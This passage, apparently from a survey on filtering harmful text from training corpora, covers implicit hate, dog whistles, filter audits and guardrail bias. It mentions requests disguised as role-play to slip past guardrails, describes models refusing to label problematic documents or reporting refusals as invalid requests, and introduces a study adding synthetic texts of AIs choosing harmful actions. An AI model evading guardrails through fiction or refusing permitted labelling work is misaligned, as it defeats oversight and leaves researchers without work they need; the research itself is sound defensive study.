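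A stance label can't settle this, because the two sides may agree that the author doesn't approve of rape and still disagree about the story, so the developer has to make a policy decision. A separate topic label for eroticised coercion would let the developer apply that decision consistently without also removing survivors' stories. Sexual content involving children needs its own label and a stricter rule that removes it regardless of stance or genre.

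#### Instructions inside a story

Weapon-making instructions are as usable in a thriller as in a manual, and people who want to misuse chatbots exploit this by disguising requests as fiction. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small guardrail model, reports that the model's main weakness in catching harm was requests hidden in role-play or elaborate stories. Its main type of false positive was harmless text flagged for alarming words.

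A rule about usable detail can pass a thriller in which a character "mixed the chemicals he had stolen", because that gives the reader no steps to follow. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar rule, which treats a text as unsafe only if it provides steps someone could act on. Some models still flagged requests that merely mentioned a harmful procedure, so a developer also needs to check for this error.

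A developer can run the test with harmless procedures, such as repairing a bicycle brake, instead of bomb instructions. For each procedure, the developer can write the same steps as a manual and as dialogue between two characters, then write a third version that mentions the procedure without explaining it. The scorer should give the manual and the dialogue the same label for usable detail, and the third version a lower one.

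## Finding endorsement that uses no harmful words

The tests so far mostly check whether scorers wrongly flag harmless text. Developers also need to test whether scorers miss endorsement. The polite essay about the Orlans (E) is a typical case, because it calls for all of them to leave without using any word that a blocklist would include.

Most research on this problem concerns implicit hate speech. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines it as coded or indirect language that disparages people for characteristics such as race or gender. A writer can also recommend starvation or fraud in pleasant terms, but there is much less evidence about those subjects.

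### Six forms of hidden endorsement

A dog whistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for most people and a second meaning for an in-group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which usually means "worldly" but which some antisemites use to mean "Jewish". A speaker who is criticized can claim to have meant only the ordinary sense. A euphemism is less secretive, because most readers can work out what it refers to.

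The table shows these and four other forms, each with a harmless text on the same subject. In the examples, "late arrivals" is an invented code for the Orlans.

| Form | Hidden endorsement | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Coded term | "The late arrivals have had their turn. You know what comes next." | An article explaining that "late arrivals" is code for Orlans |
| Euphemism | "An orderly resettlement would give both peoples room to breathe." | A report that officials called the expulsion "resettlement" |
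| Selected facts | A page that lists every theft by an Orlan and no others | A police log of all thefts |
| Approving quotation | The 1887 editorial under the heading "Still true today" | The same editorial in a historian's chapter |
| Mock news or scholarship | A paper with footnotes "proving" that Orlans cannot farm | A study of crop yields on Orlan farms |
| "Just asking questions" | "Why can't we ask what Orlans do with the missing children?" | "What do Orlans eat at weddings?" |

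Selected facts are especially hard to label. If a website puts each theft on its own page, every page may be accurate and neutral, and a labeller who sees only one page should record the stance as "neither". ElSherief and colleagues cite the headline "three Muslims convicted" as a case that depends on context, since a hate group can post it as propaganda and a newspaper can print it as news.

Stance labels that record what a reasonable reader would take a text to express can miss dog whistles, because their authors intend most readers to miss the code. Labellers should instead consider what a reader who knows the code would understand, because a language model can learn codes from its training data. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-3, a model from 2020, on a set of dog whistles, and for 80.3% of them at least one of its answers gave the covert meaning.

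### The founding datasets

Older hate-speech datasets contain mostly open abuse, because researchers often collected posts by searching for slurs. In two well-known datasets, about 70% of the hateful posts contain profanity. ElSherief and colleagues instead collected tweets from US hate groups and removed those with openly hateful terms. About 40% of the 22,584 tweets in their dataset are hateful, and only 3.2% of the hateful tweets contain profanity. They tested two existing classifiers on these tweets, along with versions of BERT they had trained on the dataset.

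| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HateSonar | 39.9% | 48.6% |
| Perspective | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| BERT | 72.1% | 66.0% |
| BERT with extra paraphrased examples | 67.8% | 73.2% |

The reported accuracy implies that about 36% of the test tweets were hateful, so HateSonar did little better than flagging tweets at random. But the comparison is unfair to HateSonar because the researchers had already used it to remove tweets it rated offensive.

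The version of BERT with the highest recall missed 36.3% of tweets in the "incitement" category, a higher share than in any other. This category is the closest to endorsement because it includes praise for hate groups and their ideas. In a sample of 100 misses, only 15 involved coded symbols, so even a complete list of codes would have fixed only about that many. In 25, the harm depended on how the tweet presented a person or group.

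*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) contains 274,186 statements that GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups. Half were meant to be harmful and half harmless, and 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs. The equal split matters because over 93% of mentions of Jewish people in one older dataset were in toxic posts. A classifier trained on such data can score well by treating any mention of Jewish people as hateful.

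Hartvigsen and colleagues then trained HateBERT, a small classifier for abusive language, on some of these statements. Before this training, it ranked a hateful text above a harmless one 47% to 60% of the time on three datasets of human writing. Afterward, it did so 66% to 71% of the time. It reached 96% on ToxiGen's own test statements, so much of what it learned may apply only to GPT-3's writing. The training labels were also unreliable. When people checked a sample of statements that GPT-3 had written from hateful examples by its usual method, they judged only 67.7% harmful. A HateBERT model trained on ToxiGen still missed 77.8% of the hateful statements in Gligorić and colleagues' paired test.

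Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, mostly from the United States. When they asked GPT-3 what a term meant, it gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of its answers. That share rose to 54.3% when the prompt defined dog whistles and hinted at a secret meaning. They also filled 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles. Perspective gave the sentences with dog whistles much lower toxicity scores than the same sentences with ordinary group names.

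### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work suggests that language models can explain coded terms well if they see how people use them. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) asked a model to define in-group words from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one, and had experts check the definitions. For Incels, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the model saw only the word and an explanation of in-group language. With fuller instructions and ten posts containing the word, 90.3% were correct. The figure for Stormfront was 73.5%, perhaps because its users rely more on acronyms and symbols, whose meaning is hard to infer from context.

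In-group language can be about harmless subjects, so a correct definition doesn't reveal whether a post endorses anything. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) tested the more relevant task of identifying hateful posts. Ordinary prompting detected 42% to 59% of them, while a system of several model agents with information about the targeted communities detected 75%. The scores imply that the multi-agent system wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless posts. The hateful posts it missed included stereotypes that take wider social and political knowledge to recognise.

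People also disagree about what counts as hidden hatred. When ElSherief and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort implicit hate into six categories, the workers agreed less than 30% of the time. Trained research assistants reached 0.61 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, and later 0.55. Some disagreements are about the definition itself. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) uses a widely adopted definition but acknowledges disagreement over whether calling Israel's existence "a racist endeavor" is antisemitic.

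Broad questions seem to produce more reliable labels. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) found that language models could identify antisemitic posts fairly reliably with a detailed codebook, but that they confused closely related types of antisemitism. A developer may therefore do better with a few stance labels than with a long list of rhetorical techniques.

### Hidden endorsement in training corpora

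*Towards Safer Pretraining* gives separate results for ideological harm, such as health disinformation and pseudoscience. Such pages often look like news or scholarship.

| Scorer, on ideological harm | Compared with | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with GPT-4o | Specialists' labels | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| HarmFormer | The prompt's labels | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The prompt missed about 21 of the test set's 50 Toxic pages in this category, its lowest recall among the five harms. HarmFormer's recall again covers only pages that the prompt flagged. If HarmFormer does equally well on the prompt's correct and incorrect flags, only about 32% of the harmful pages get flagged at both steps. HarmFormer may also find some pages that the prompt missed.

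Scholarly form can mislead a scorer. One text in the paper cites a named doctor's published findings that microwave ovens alter DNA and can lead to cancer, and the prompt labelled it Topical. Ordinary filters do not seem to remove such pages. The prompt labelled 0.2% of Common Crawl pages Toxic for ideological harm, compared with 0.5% in C4 and 0.6% in FineWeb, both already filtered.

Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, looked for extremist text in 200,000 random documents from Dolma. They had several language models apply three definitions of extremism, then used GPT-4o mini to recheck what the models flagged. Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, read 30 documents that had passed both steps and classified ten as extremist and another six as hate speech. Because the sample is small, the true share of extremist or hate speech among documents that passed both steps could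 be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

One of the other documents was written to make extreme ideas seem normal. The researchers note that writers often design such texts to stay within platform rules. A model flagged this one, but nobody checked the documents that the models did not flag, so the number of similar texts they missed is unknown.

Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that at least one Dolma document in 2,000 contains extremism or hate speech. At that rate, a scorer that finds 75% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones would find 75 harmful documents in the sample and flag about 6,000 harmless ones. The multi-agent system had these error rates on short posts, so its results on documents could differ.

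### How a classifier inherits the errors of a word list

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents that endorse expelling the Orlans. Of these, 400 use slurs and 600 are polite, like the essay. A developer labels the corpus with a word list, which marks only the 400 documents with slurs as harmful. A classifier trained on these labels is therefore trained on 600 endorsements labeled "harmless".

Training rewards the classifier for reproducing those labels. If it does so perfectly, its recall measured against the word list's labels is 100%, but it finds only 40% of the documents that endorse expulsion. More training data labelled the same way would not help. A classifier can partly average out random labelling mistakes, but these are systematic, because the word list misses polite documents that contain none of its words.

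Keyword searches cause a similar problem even when people write the labels. If a developer looks for training examples by searching for slurs, the labellers never see the polite essay. A developer can avoid both problems by having people label a random sample of documents that the first scorer passed, along with essays and articles from known advocates of the harm. The developer should keep some of these documents out of the training data to use as a test.

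### What happens when a scorer looks for hidden approval

A prompt that tells a model to look for hidden meanings can make it find them in harmless text. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) asked three models, all now old, to find hateful statements in collections of implicit hate. Llama 2 and Mixtral often flagged harmless statements that mentioned minorities or sensitive subjects, such as a news headline about vandals targeting the home of Black women in Maryland. On tweets from Latent Hatred, Mixtral's recall was 20 to 50 percentage points higher than its precision, depending on the prompt.

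The models' confidence stayed within a narrow range whether their answers were right or wrong, so it was little help in finding these mistakes. A developer who rechecks only low-confidence cases could miss many errors.

Newer models make similar mistakes on training documents. Four of the 30 documents that Mattheis read were news articles about extremism or terrorism, and another argued against extremism. Nikolaev and Mattheis found large differences between models. With all three definitions in the prompt, Llama 3.3 flagged 1,262 of the 200,000 documents and Gemma 4 flagged 390. GPT-4o mini confirmed 280 of Llama's flags and 217 of Gemma's.

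Models show the same trade-off between recall and precision on coded language outside politics. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on Chinese online reviews in which reviewers disguised their opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the largest share of coded reviews but lost precision, while a small Qwen model had the highest precision. Higher recall does not always lower precision, however. The multi-agent system found more hateful posts than ordinary prompts did without flagging more harmless ones, perhaps because it gave the models relevant information as well as instructions to check more closely.

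Adding a code word to a blocklist gives the scorer no such information. Suppose 1,000 pages contain "late arrivals". Of these, 900 refer to trains or theatre audiences, 60 explain the code, and 40 use it against Orlans. Blocking the term would catch all 40, but with a precision of 4%. It would also remove the 60 pages from which a model could learn what the code means.

This can happen with real terms too. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) describes extremists who use "abdul", an ordinary Muslim name, as a code word, and recommends that platforms include coded terms in their moderation. A simple word list that included it would flag any page about a person called Abdul.

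The speakers who use a coded term can also shift over time from people who endorse its message to people who criticise it. In 1988, George Bush's presidential campaign ran an advert about Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of murder, and critics soon called it racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that members of Congress who mentioned Horton in 1988 were very conservative, but those who mentioned him later were more liberal. Many of the later speakers were probably criticising the advert, so a scorer that treated his name as a racist code would increasingly flag the critics.

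### Remedies and their risks

#### Reading the whole document

A single sentence may not reveal a text's stance, as with the essay on the Orlans. In 19% of the misses that ElSherief and colleagues examined, the meaning depended on how parts of the tweet related to each other, as in "I like him and he's white". BERT had the full text of those tweets and still missed the connection, so scoring a larger unit of text helps only if the model can connect its parts.

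Longer texts can also hide endorsement. Thirty pages of accurate farming statistics may make one paragraph about the Orlans' "unsuitability" look like scholarship. A developer can test for this by scoring the same endorsement in a single paragraph, a page and a long report. If recall falls as the text gets longer, the two-stage check of individual passages is safer.

#### Using information about the source

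When a page endorses harm through the facts it selects or by quoting someone with approval, its words alone may not reveal its stance, but its address or publisher can help. Nikolaev and Mattheis told their models to ignore the source and author. Mattheis then couldn't classify four of the 30 documents without more context, and thought another might count as extremist depending on where it first appeared.

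A list of bad websites is a much weaker tool. Nikolaev and Mattheis checked which websites the documents Mattheis had classified as extremist or hateful came from, and concluded that this information has "only limited value" for screening. Most of the clearly extremist sites had contributed only one document each to the sample, and other harmful texts were comments on message boards and informational sites. Another flagged site was an archive of leaked chats from extremist groups, and blocking it would remove evidence collected to expose those groups.

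Source information can also lead a scorer to flag a harmless text because of where it appeared. De Kock and colleagues found that adding example posts to a prompt helped models recognise in-group words but also made them mislabel ordinary words more often. They suggest this may be because the prompt identified the forum the posts came from.

To test whether a scorer flags harmless text because of its website, a developer can score the same bread recipe with a newspaper's address, a hate group's address and no address. The recipe should pass all three times. Repeating the test with the list of Orlan thefts shows whether the source helps when it should. It is reasonable to let the source decide only cases that the text leaves unclear, and never to flag a page for its address alone.

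#### Keeping a glossary up to date

A glossary is more useful as reference material for a language model than as a blocklist. When a listed term appears, the developer can add its ordinary meaning, its coded meaning and a few examples with dates to the prompt, then ask the model which meaning fits. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) used language models to make this kind of decision when building a large collection of dog whistles in context. One of its examples is "soy", which can mean the food or imply that someone is liberal and therefore weak.

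The results on forum language support including examples in a glossary entry, but examples can mislead. De Kock and colleagues gave a model ten posts containing "apache", which Incels users use both for the helicopter and in a transphobic joke. All ten happened to be about helicopters. Glossary entries should therefore include examples of both meanings. Each entry also needs a date so reviewers can check whether people still use the code.

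The people who maintain a glossary need examples of current hateful language, which a safety filter may have removed from their scorer's training data. De Kock and colleagues trained a small model on about 18 million posts from the two forums before teaching it to rate radical content. On the best-performing version of the task, its F1 rose from 56.9 to 61.3, and training on Incels posts alone raised it to 62.1. Adding such text can therefore improve a detector, although the experiment doesn't measure the damage from removing it. De Kock and colleagues suggest using separate models to generate text and detect extremism, which would let a developer keep hateful text for the detector without training the main model on it.

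#### Asking what the reader should conclude

Before judging a text, a scorer can also state the conclusion it leads the reader towards. The essay leads the reader to conclude that every Orlan should leave, and the fact-check (B) that the leaflet exaggerated how many farms the Orlans own. A reviewer can then judge the stated conclusion without decoding the whole text.

ElSherief and colleagues collected people's descriptions of what 6,346 hateful tweets implied and trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write similar descriptions. For the tweet "white revolution is the only solution", people wrote that white people are superior to other races, and GPT-2 wrote that non-white people are inferior. But every tweet in this experiment was hateful, so GPT-2 never had to identify a text with no hateful message. A model trained only on such examples could wrongly attribute a hateful message to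 a police log.

Models can also give a wrong explanation for a correct verdict. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-4 about "did you see Kyle?", which sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 recognised the message as white supremacist but made up the reason. According to *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), methods that use large models to explain implicit hate are expensive and prone to making up information.

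A developer can limit these errors by allowing the answer "no harmful conclusion" and requiring the model to quote the sentences that support any other answer. The developer can then test the prompt on the harmless texts in the table of six forms. If the model finds a call for expulsion in the question about wedding food, the prompt is making it infer harm too readily.

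## Auditing what a filter removes

Tests on chosen texts show which mistakes a scorer makes, but not how often it makes them in a real corpus. To find out, a developer can run an audit, in which people read and judge a random sample of flagged and unflagged documents. Developers rarely publish such audits. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and singled out Dolma's builders for checking how their toxicity classifier treats different dialects of English.

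### How discussion lowers precision

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, labelled Toxic, Topical or Safe as in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. A filter is meant to remove only the Toxic ones.

| Label | Documents | Share flagged | Number flagged | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 30,000 | 80% | 24,000 | 56% |
| Topical | 70,000 | 20% | 14,000 | 33% |
| Safe | 900,000 | 0.5% | 4,500 | 11% |

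Precision is 56%, and a third of what the filter removes is discussion. Cutting the flag rate for Topical documents from 20% to 5% would raise precision to 75%. Cutting the flag rate for Safe documents by the same factor of four, or catching 95% of Toxic documents instead of 80%, would raise it to only 61%. Precision on the Toxic and Safe documents alone is 84%, so a developer whose test set had no Topical documents would miss the problem.

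This example uses invented error rates, but its shares of Toxic and Topical documents are within the ranges the Microsoft team found on the web. The next table applies the same error rates to the team's figures for three corpora.

| Corpus | Toxic | Topical | Precision | Discussion as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 74% | 15% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 48% | 39% |
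| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 55% | 37% |

The same filter would be correct about three-quarters of the time on raw web pages and less than half the time on C4, which has fewer Toxic pages and twice the share of Topical ones. A developer should audit a filter on the text it will process, after any earlier filters have run. The team's figures for the shares of Toxic and Topical pages come from its GPT-4o prompt, so they include that prompt's errors.

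### Sampling by genre

A single precision figure doesn't show which kinds of text a filter gets wrong. An audit can estimate error rates for each genre in five steps:

1. Run the filter over the corpus and record each document's score, length in tokens and flagged passages.
2. Label each document's genre with a small classifier.
3. Split the documents into groups by genre and by whether the filter flagged them, then draw a random sample from each group.
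4. Have at least two people judge each sampled document in context, without telling them what the filter decided.
5. Multiply the error rate in each sample by the size of its group, then add up the results.

Suitable genre classifiers already exist. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained one small model to sort web pages into 24 topics and another to sort them into 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. Automatically clustering pages by overall similarity is a poor substitute, because the clusters in that study matched topics much better than formats. Clustering could therefore group a news report about suicide with a post that encourages it.

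The genre classifier will misclassify some documents, but this doesn't bias the overall estimate. The auditor samples at random within each group and weights the results by group size, which keeps the estimate valid however the groups were formed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains this for a similar design, which groups a model's answers by the model's confidence. Misclassified documents do affect the figures for individual genres.

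Suppose the 42,500 flagged documents in the example are 10,000 news articles, 2,500 works of fiction and 30,000 other pages, and people read 200 from each group.

| Genre | Wrongly flagged, of 200 | Estimated total wrongly flagged | Average length in tokens | Tokens wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 130 | 6,500 | 1,000 | 6.5 million |
| Fiction | 144 | 1,800 | 10,000 | 18 million |
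| Other | 68 | 10,200 | 400 | 4.1 million |

The estimated total is 18,500 wrongly flagged documents, or 44% of those flagged, which matches the precision of 56%. Pooling the 600 judgements would give an error rate of 57%, because equal samples over-represent news and fiction. With 200 documents per genre, each genre's rate has a random error of about seven percentage points either way.

The developer should also report what share of each genre's acceptable documents the filter removes. If the corpus has 20,000 acceptable works of fiction, the filter removes 9% of them. Across all genres it removes only 1.9% of acceptable documents, so reporting only the overall rate would hide the higher rate for fiction.

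### Counting tokens as well as documents

Fiction accounts for 10% of the wrongly flagged documents in the example but 63% of the wrongly removed tokens. Token counts matter because a model trains on tokens, and removing a few long books can discard more text than removing many short comments. C4's blocklist, for instance, removed 8% of documents but 21% of tokens.

One quality filter can remove more documents than another but far fewer tokens. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pipeline for preparing web text, reports both counts for each of its filters. A rule against pages with too few words removed 9 million documents, nearly four times as many as a rule about the proportion of alphabetic words. But the second rule removed almost five times as many tokens, because the documents it removed averaged about 960 tokens, compared with 52 for the short pages.

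A developer can also build length into the sampling. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. For a training corpus, tokens can take the place of views. Let document j have tⱼ tokens and probability pⱼ of being drawn, and let yⱼ be 1 if the filter wrongly removed it and 0 otherwise. The estimated share of tokens wrongly removed is then:

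Σ(tⱼyⱼ / pⱼ) / Σ(tⱼ / pⱼ)

Both sums run over the sampled documents. Dividing by pⱼ corrects for drawing some documents more often than others. Pinterest uses one daily sample for all its breakdowns, such as by country or content age. A developer who records genre, website and language can also use one sample for all three breakdowns, but will need to draw more documents from any genre with few in the sample.

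### Estimating what the filter misses

The filter in the example passes 957,500 documents, of which 6,000 (about 0.6%) are Toxic. A random sample of 1,000 passed documents would contain about six Toxic ones. Because that is so few, the 95% confidence interval for recall would be wide, from about 66% to 90%.

Sampling by score estimates recall more precisely for the same work. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this on paragraphs from a central bank's business interviews, few of which were about wages. The researchers split the paragraphs into ten groups by the model's predicted probability, drew 60 from each, and weighted the results. Over 1,000 repetitions, the recall estimates varied less than half as much as those from ordinary random samples.

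This method helps most when the missed documents have fairly high scores. The polite essay about the Orlans (E) might score close to zero, so the developer still has to sample low-scoring documents. Dobi and colleagues favour content with a high risk score but add a small constant to every item's weight, so even the lowest-scoring items can be selected.

People also need to read the unflagged sample. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hateful comments on TikTok, used one language model to discard off-topic comments and another to check 500 of the discarded comments. The paper acknowledges that human labels would be a stronger check, since two models can make the same mistakes.

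### An audit of four filters and three guardrails

Stranisci and colleagues audited four filters and three guardrail models on sentences from 102,727 English web pages that mentioned people's gender or origin. Two of the filters were word lists, Shutterstock's sexual vocabulary and a list of slurs from Hatebase, and two were classifiers, Dolma's and HateBERT. The guardrail models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came with a safety benchmark called SALAD-Bench. At least one filter flagged 72,659 of the sentences. For comparison, the researchers took 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same pages.

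All three guardrails agreed more with Shutterstock's list than with the other filters, so a developer can't treat a guardrail as an independent check on that list. This agreement doesn't prove that the guardrails react to single words, because the guardrails and the list both target sexual content and would flag much of the same pornography.

The guardrails also flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences that every filter had passed. About two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags on these sentences concerned intellectual property or privacy, which the filters were not designed to detect. But MD-Judge flagged 2,948 of the sentences for toxicity or harmful portrayals of people, which three of the filters do target.

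#### Flag rates for different groups

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
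| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Shutterstock's list and all three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences about cisgender people. The other three filters showed no such increase. The percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they don't mean that Shutterstock's list would remove 77% of all mentions of transgender people.

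A group may also have a higher flag rate because it appears in pornography more often, rather than because the filter makes more errors. In their earlier study, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that Shutterstock's list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. But the occupation that filters removed most often for Western women was pornographic actor, so some of that gap may come from correct removals. A developer could measure over-flagging directly by comparing the groups' flag rates only on sentences that people have judged acceptable.

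The most extreme result was for Central America. Shutterstock's list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned the region, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The researchers included any region with at least 50 sentences and calculated confidence intervals for flag rates as if each sentence were independent. Repeated text from a few websites could therefore explain much of the result. An auditor who finds such a rate should read the sentences and count their source websites.

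#### What the annotators would keep

In the sample of 500 sentences, the two linguistics students would have kept 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged and 88.5% of those that filters had flagged. After deciding whether to remove a sentence, they could also describe what harm might result from keeping it and from removing it. The researchers sorted these answers into categories.

| Subject | Harm of keeping | Sentences | Harm of removing | Sentences |
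|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as goods | 41 | Makes sex workers less visible | 22 |
| Race | Objectifies people by race | 32 | Reduces a group's representation | 37 |
| Politics | Spreads slanted framing | 17 | Loses a political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Loses practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Spreads hatred or discrimination | 14 | Loses first-person testimony | 16 |

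Asking annotators about both harms is worth copying, because annotators who are asked only about toxicity have no reason to consider the harm of removing a document. Counting their answers by genre would show a developer what kind of loss each filter causes.

The percentages are less useful, partly because a sentence the students would keep isn't necessarily a false positive. They would have kept a sentence claiming that Democrats were letting in foreigners to gain voters, since removing it would lose a political viewpoint. A developer who wants to remove political disinformation might call the same sentence harmful. The students would also have kept an advert for "call girls" to preserve sex workers' visibility, although they marked similar adverts for removal. Annotators in an audit need the developer's written definition of harm, with examples of such cases.

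The sample also over-represents sentences that the systems disagreed about, which affects the result because a flag is probably more likely to be wrong when other systems disagree with it. Suppose people would keep 95% of these disputed sentences and 60% of the rest. If 80% of the sample is disputed, they keep 88% of it. If only 40% of the flagged sentences in the corpus are disputed, they would keep 74% of those flagged sentences. A developer can over-sample disagreements too, but has to weight the results afterwards to match the corpus.

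The students' limited agreement (85%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46) adds to the uncertainty. If the two students removed the same number of sentences, these figures imply that each removed about 17% and that they agreed on removing only about 9%. The share of the 500 sentences worth keeping is then between 76% and 91%, depending on how one counts the split decisions. A third annotator could settle those, and a larger and more varied group would show whether other people share the students' standards.

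Seeing the sentences on their original pages might have changed some of these judgements. The audit is good evidence that filters flag a lot of text that readers would keep, but the share in a training corpus could be much lower or somewhat higher than 88.5%.

### When models do the judging

Human judgement is expensive, so developers are likely to use language models for much of an audit. Dobi and colleagues report that model labels cut Pinterest's labelling costs more than tenfold. But even a small false positive rate distorts the results when harm is rare. Suppose a model reads the 957,500 documents that the example filter passed, and it finds 90% of the Toxic ones but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would label about 14,900 documents (1.56%) Toxic, when only 6,000 are. The filter's recall would then appear to be 62% instead of 80%.

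If the developer knows the model's recall r and false positive rate f, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the estimate:

true share = (reported share − f) / (r − f)

Here that gives (1.56% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.63%, which is correct. The developer has to measure r and f against human labels on a sample drawn the same way as the audit.

Correcting with one pair of error rates for all text can make an estimate less accurate. In the news comments that Yue and Vance studied, human labels showed toxicity falling by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply, but Claude Haiku 5.5's bias against the word "you" turned this into a rise of 0.93 points. Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates increased the false rise to 2.02 points. Applying error rates from shopping pages to court records would be the equivalent mistake in an audit.

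Yue and Vance have the model predict every label and help choose which comments people read. They then use the human labels to correct the predictions. In their tests, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise.

#### Scoring harmless text as dangerous

Maini and colleagues saw more obvious errors when they compared five small language models on 128 web pages. The Llama models often gave a safety score of 4 or 5, where 5 is the most harmful, to pages that both people and GPT-4o-mini scored 0. Llama 3.1, for example, scored an article about motorised sunglasses 4 for self-harm and radiation. The article opens with a joke about Earth's last days, in which "a massive glowing ball" (the sun) sends radiation at anyone who goes outside, but the rest describes a student's electronics project. A smaller Llama model scored a regional climate forecast 3 for "Financial Advice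 and Harmful Activity".

The output format may also have raised the scores. About a quarter of the Llama models' answers didn't follow the required format, so the researchers wrote the start of each answer, which kept the models from reasoning about a page before scoring it. The researchers didn't test for this effect, but a developer could by having the models score the same pages with and without reasoning first.

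They chose a Qwen model for the final scoring instead. Reading the reasons a model gives for its highest scores is a quick way to catch such errors, since a person can see at once that sunglasses have nothing to do with self-harm. This check has to happen before the model labels training data for a smaller classifier.

#### Refusing to label a document

Commercial services sometimes return no label. When Idahl and colleagues used large models to label documents for *propella-1*, the services' content filters blocked some problematic documents, and the researchers labelled a small number by hand. The blocked documents are probably not typical of the corpus, so leaving them out would distort both an audit and a classifier's training data.

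Suppose a model labels the million documents in the example correctly, except that it refuses to label 40% of the Toxic ones and 5% of the Topical ones. If the developer drops the refusals, the share of Toxic documents appears to be 1.8% instead of 3%. If the developer counts every refusal as Toxic, the share is 3.35%, which is close to the truth, but 3,500 documents that only discuss harm get the wrong label.

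Refusals may also cluster around text about particular groups. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on rewriting hateful posts without the hatred. Mixtral refused 3.7% of posts in one dataset and 32.5% in another that names social groups much more often. Rewriting differs from labelling, but the result is a reason to report refusal rates by genre and by the groups a document mentions.

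Refusals are easy to overlook because they can look like technical faults. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* found that OpenAI's service returned an undocumented "Invalid prompt" error. DeepSeek's service described some refusals as invalid requests even though the requests were correctly formatted. A program that skips failed requests would silently drop these documents. Other refusals arrived as ordinary text, and the researchers found them by searching for typical refusal phrases. Some refusals happened only because the input was too long.

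A developer should log every missing label with its error message and retry long documents in parts. Until people have read the remaining refusals, the audit can report precision as a range. If a model labels 170 of 200 flagged news articles, finds 60 of them harmful and refuses to label the other 30, precision for news is between 30% and 45%.

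## Whether models learn differently from depicted and endorsed harm

A stance filter removes a pamphlet that calls for a massacre and keeps a novel that mourns one. This makes the model safer only if the model learns something worse from the pamphlet than from the novel. If both have the same effect, removing only endorsements leaves most of the text with that effect in the corpus, because depictions and discussions of harm are far more common.

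Researchers have studied related questions at three stages, and a model handles text differently at each:

- **Pretraining:** the model learns to predict every token of a huge corpus. Document harm scorers filter this text.
- **Fine-tuning:** the model trains further on a much smaller dataset, usually of requests and replies, and learns to produce the replies.
- **Prompting:** text in the prompt influences the model's answer but doesn't change its weights.

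A result from one training stage may not hold at another. During pretraining, the model learns to predict a quoted threat in the same way as the author's own words. During fine-tuning, a developer can put the threat in the request, so that the model receives it as input but isn't trained to produce it.

### Pretraining on good and bad machines

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI systems affects what a model does when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. They compared four versions of this corpus:

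- **Unfiltered:** the corpus as it was.
- **Filtered:** the corpus without most of its text about AI. A blocklist flagged 9.3% of the web documents, and the researchers replaced them with repeats of other documents. One part of the blocklist targeted general discussion of AI. The other targeted negative mentions of intelligent beings that aren't human, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.
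- **Bad conduct added:** the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI chooses a harmful action.
- **Good conduct added:** the unfiltered corpus plus a similar number of documents in which an AI chooses the acceptable action.

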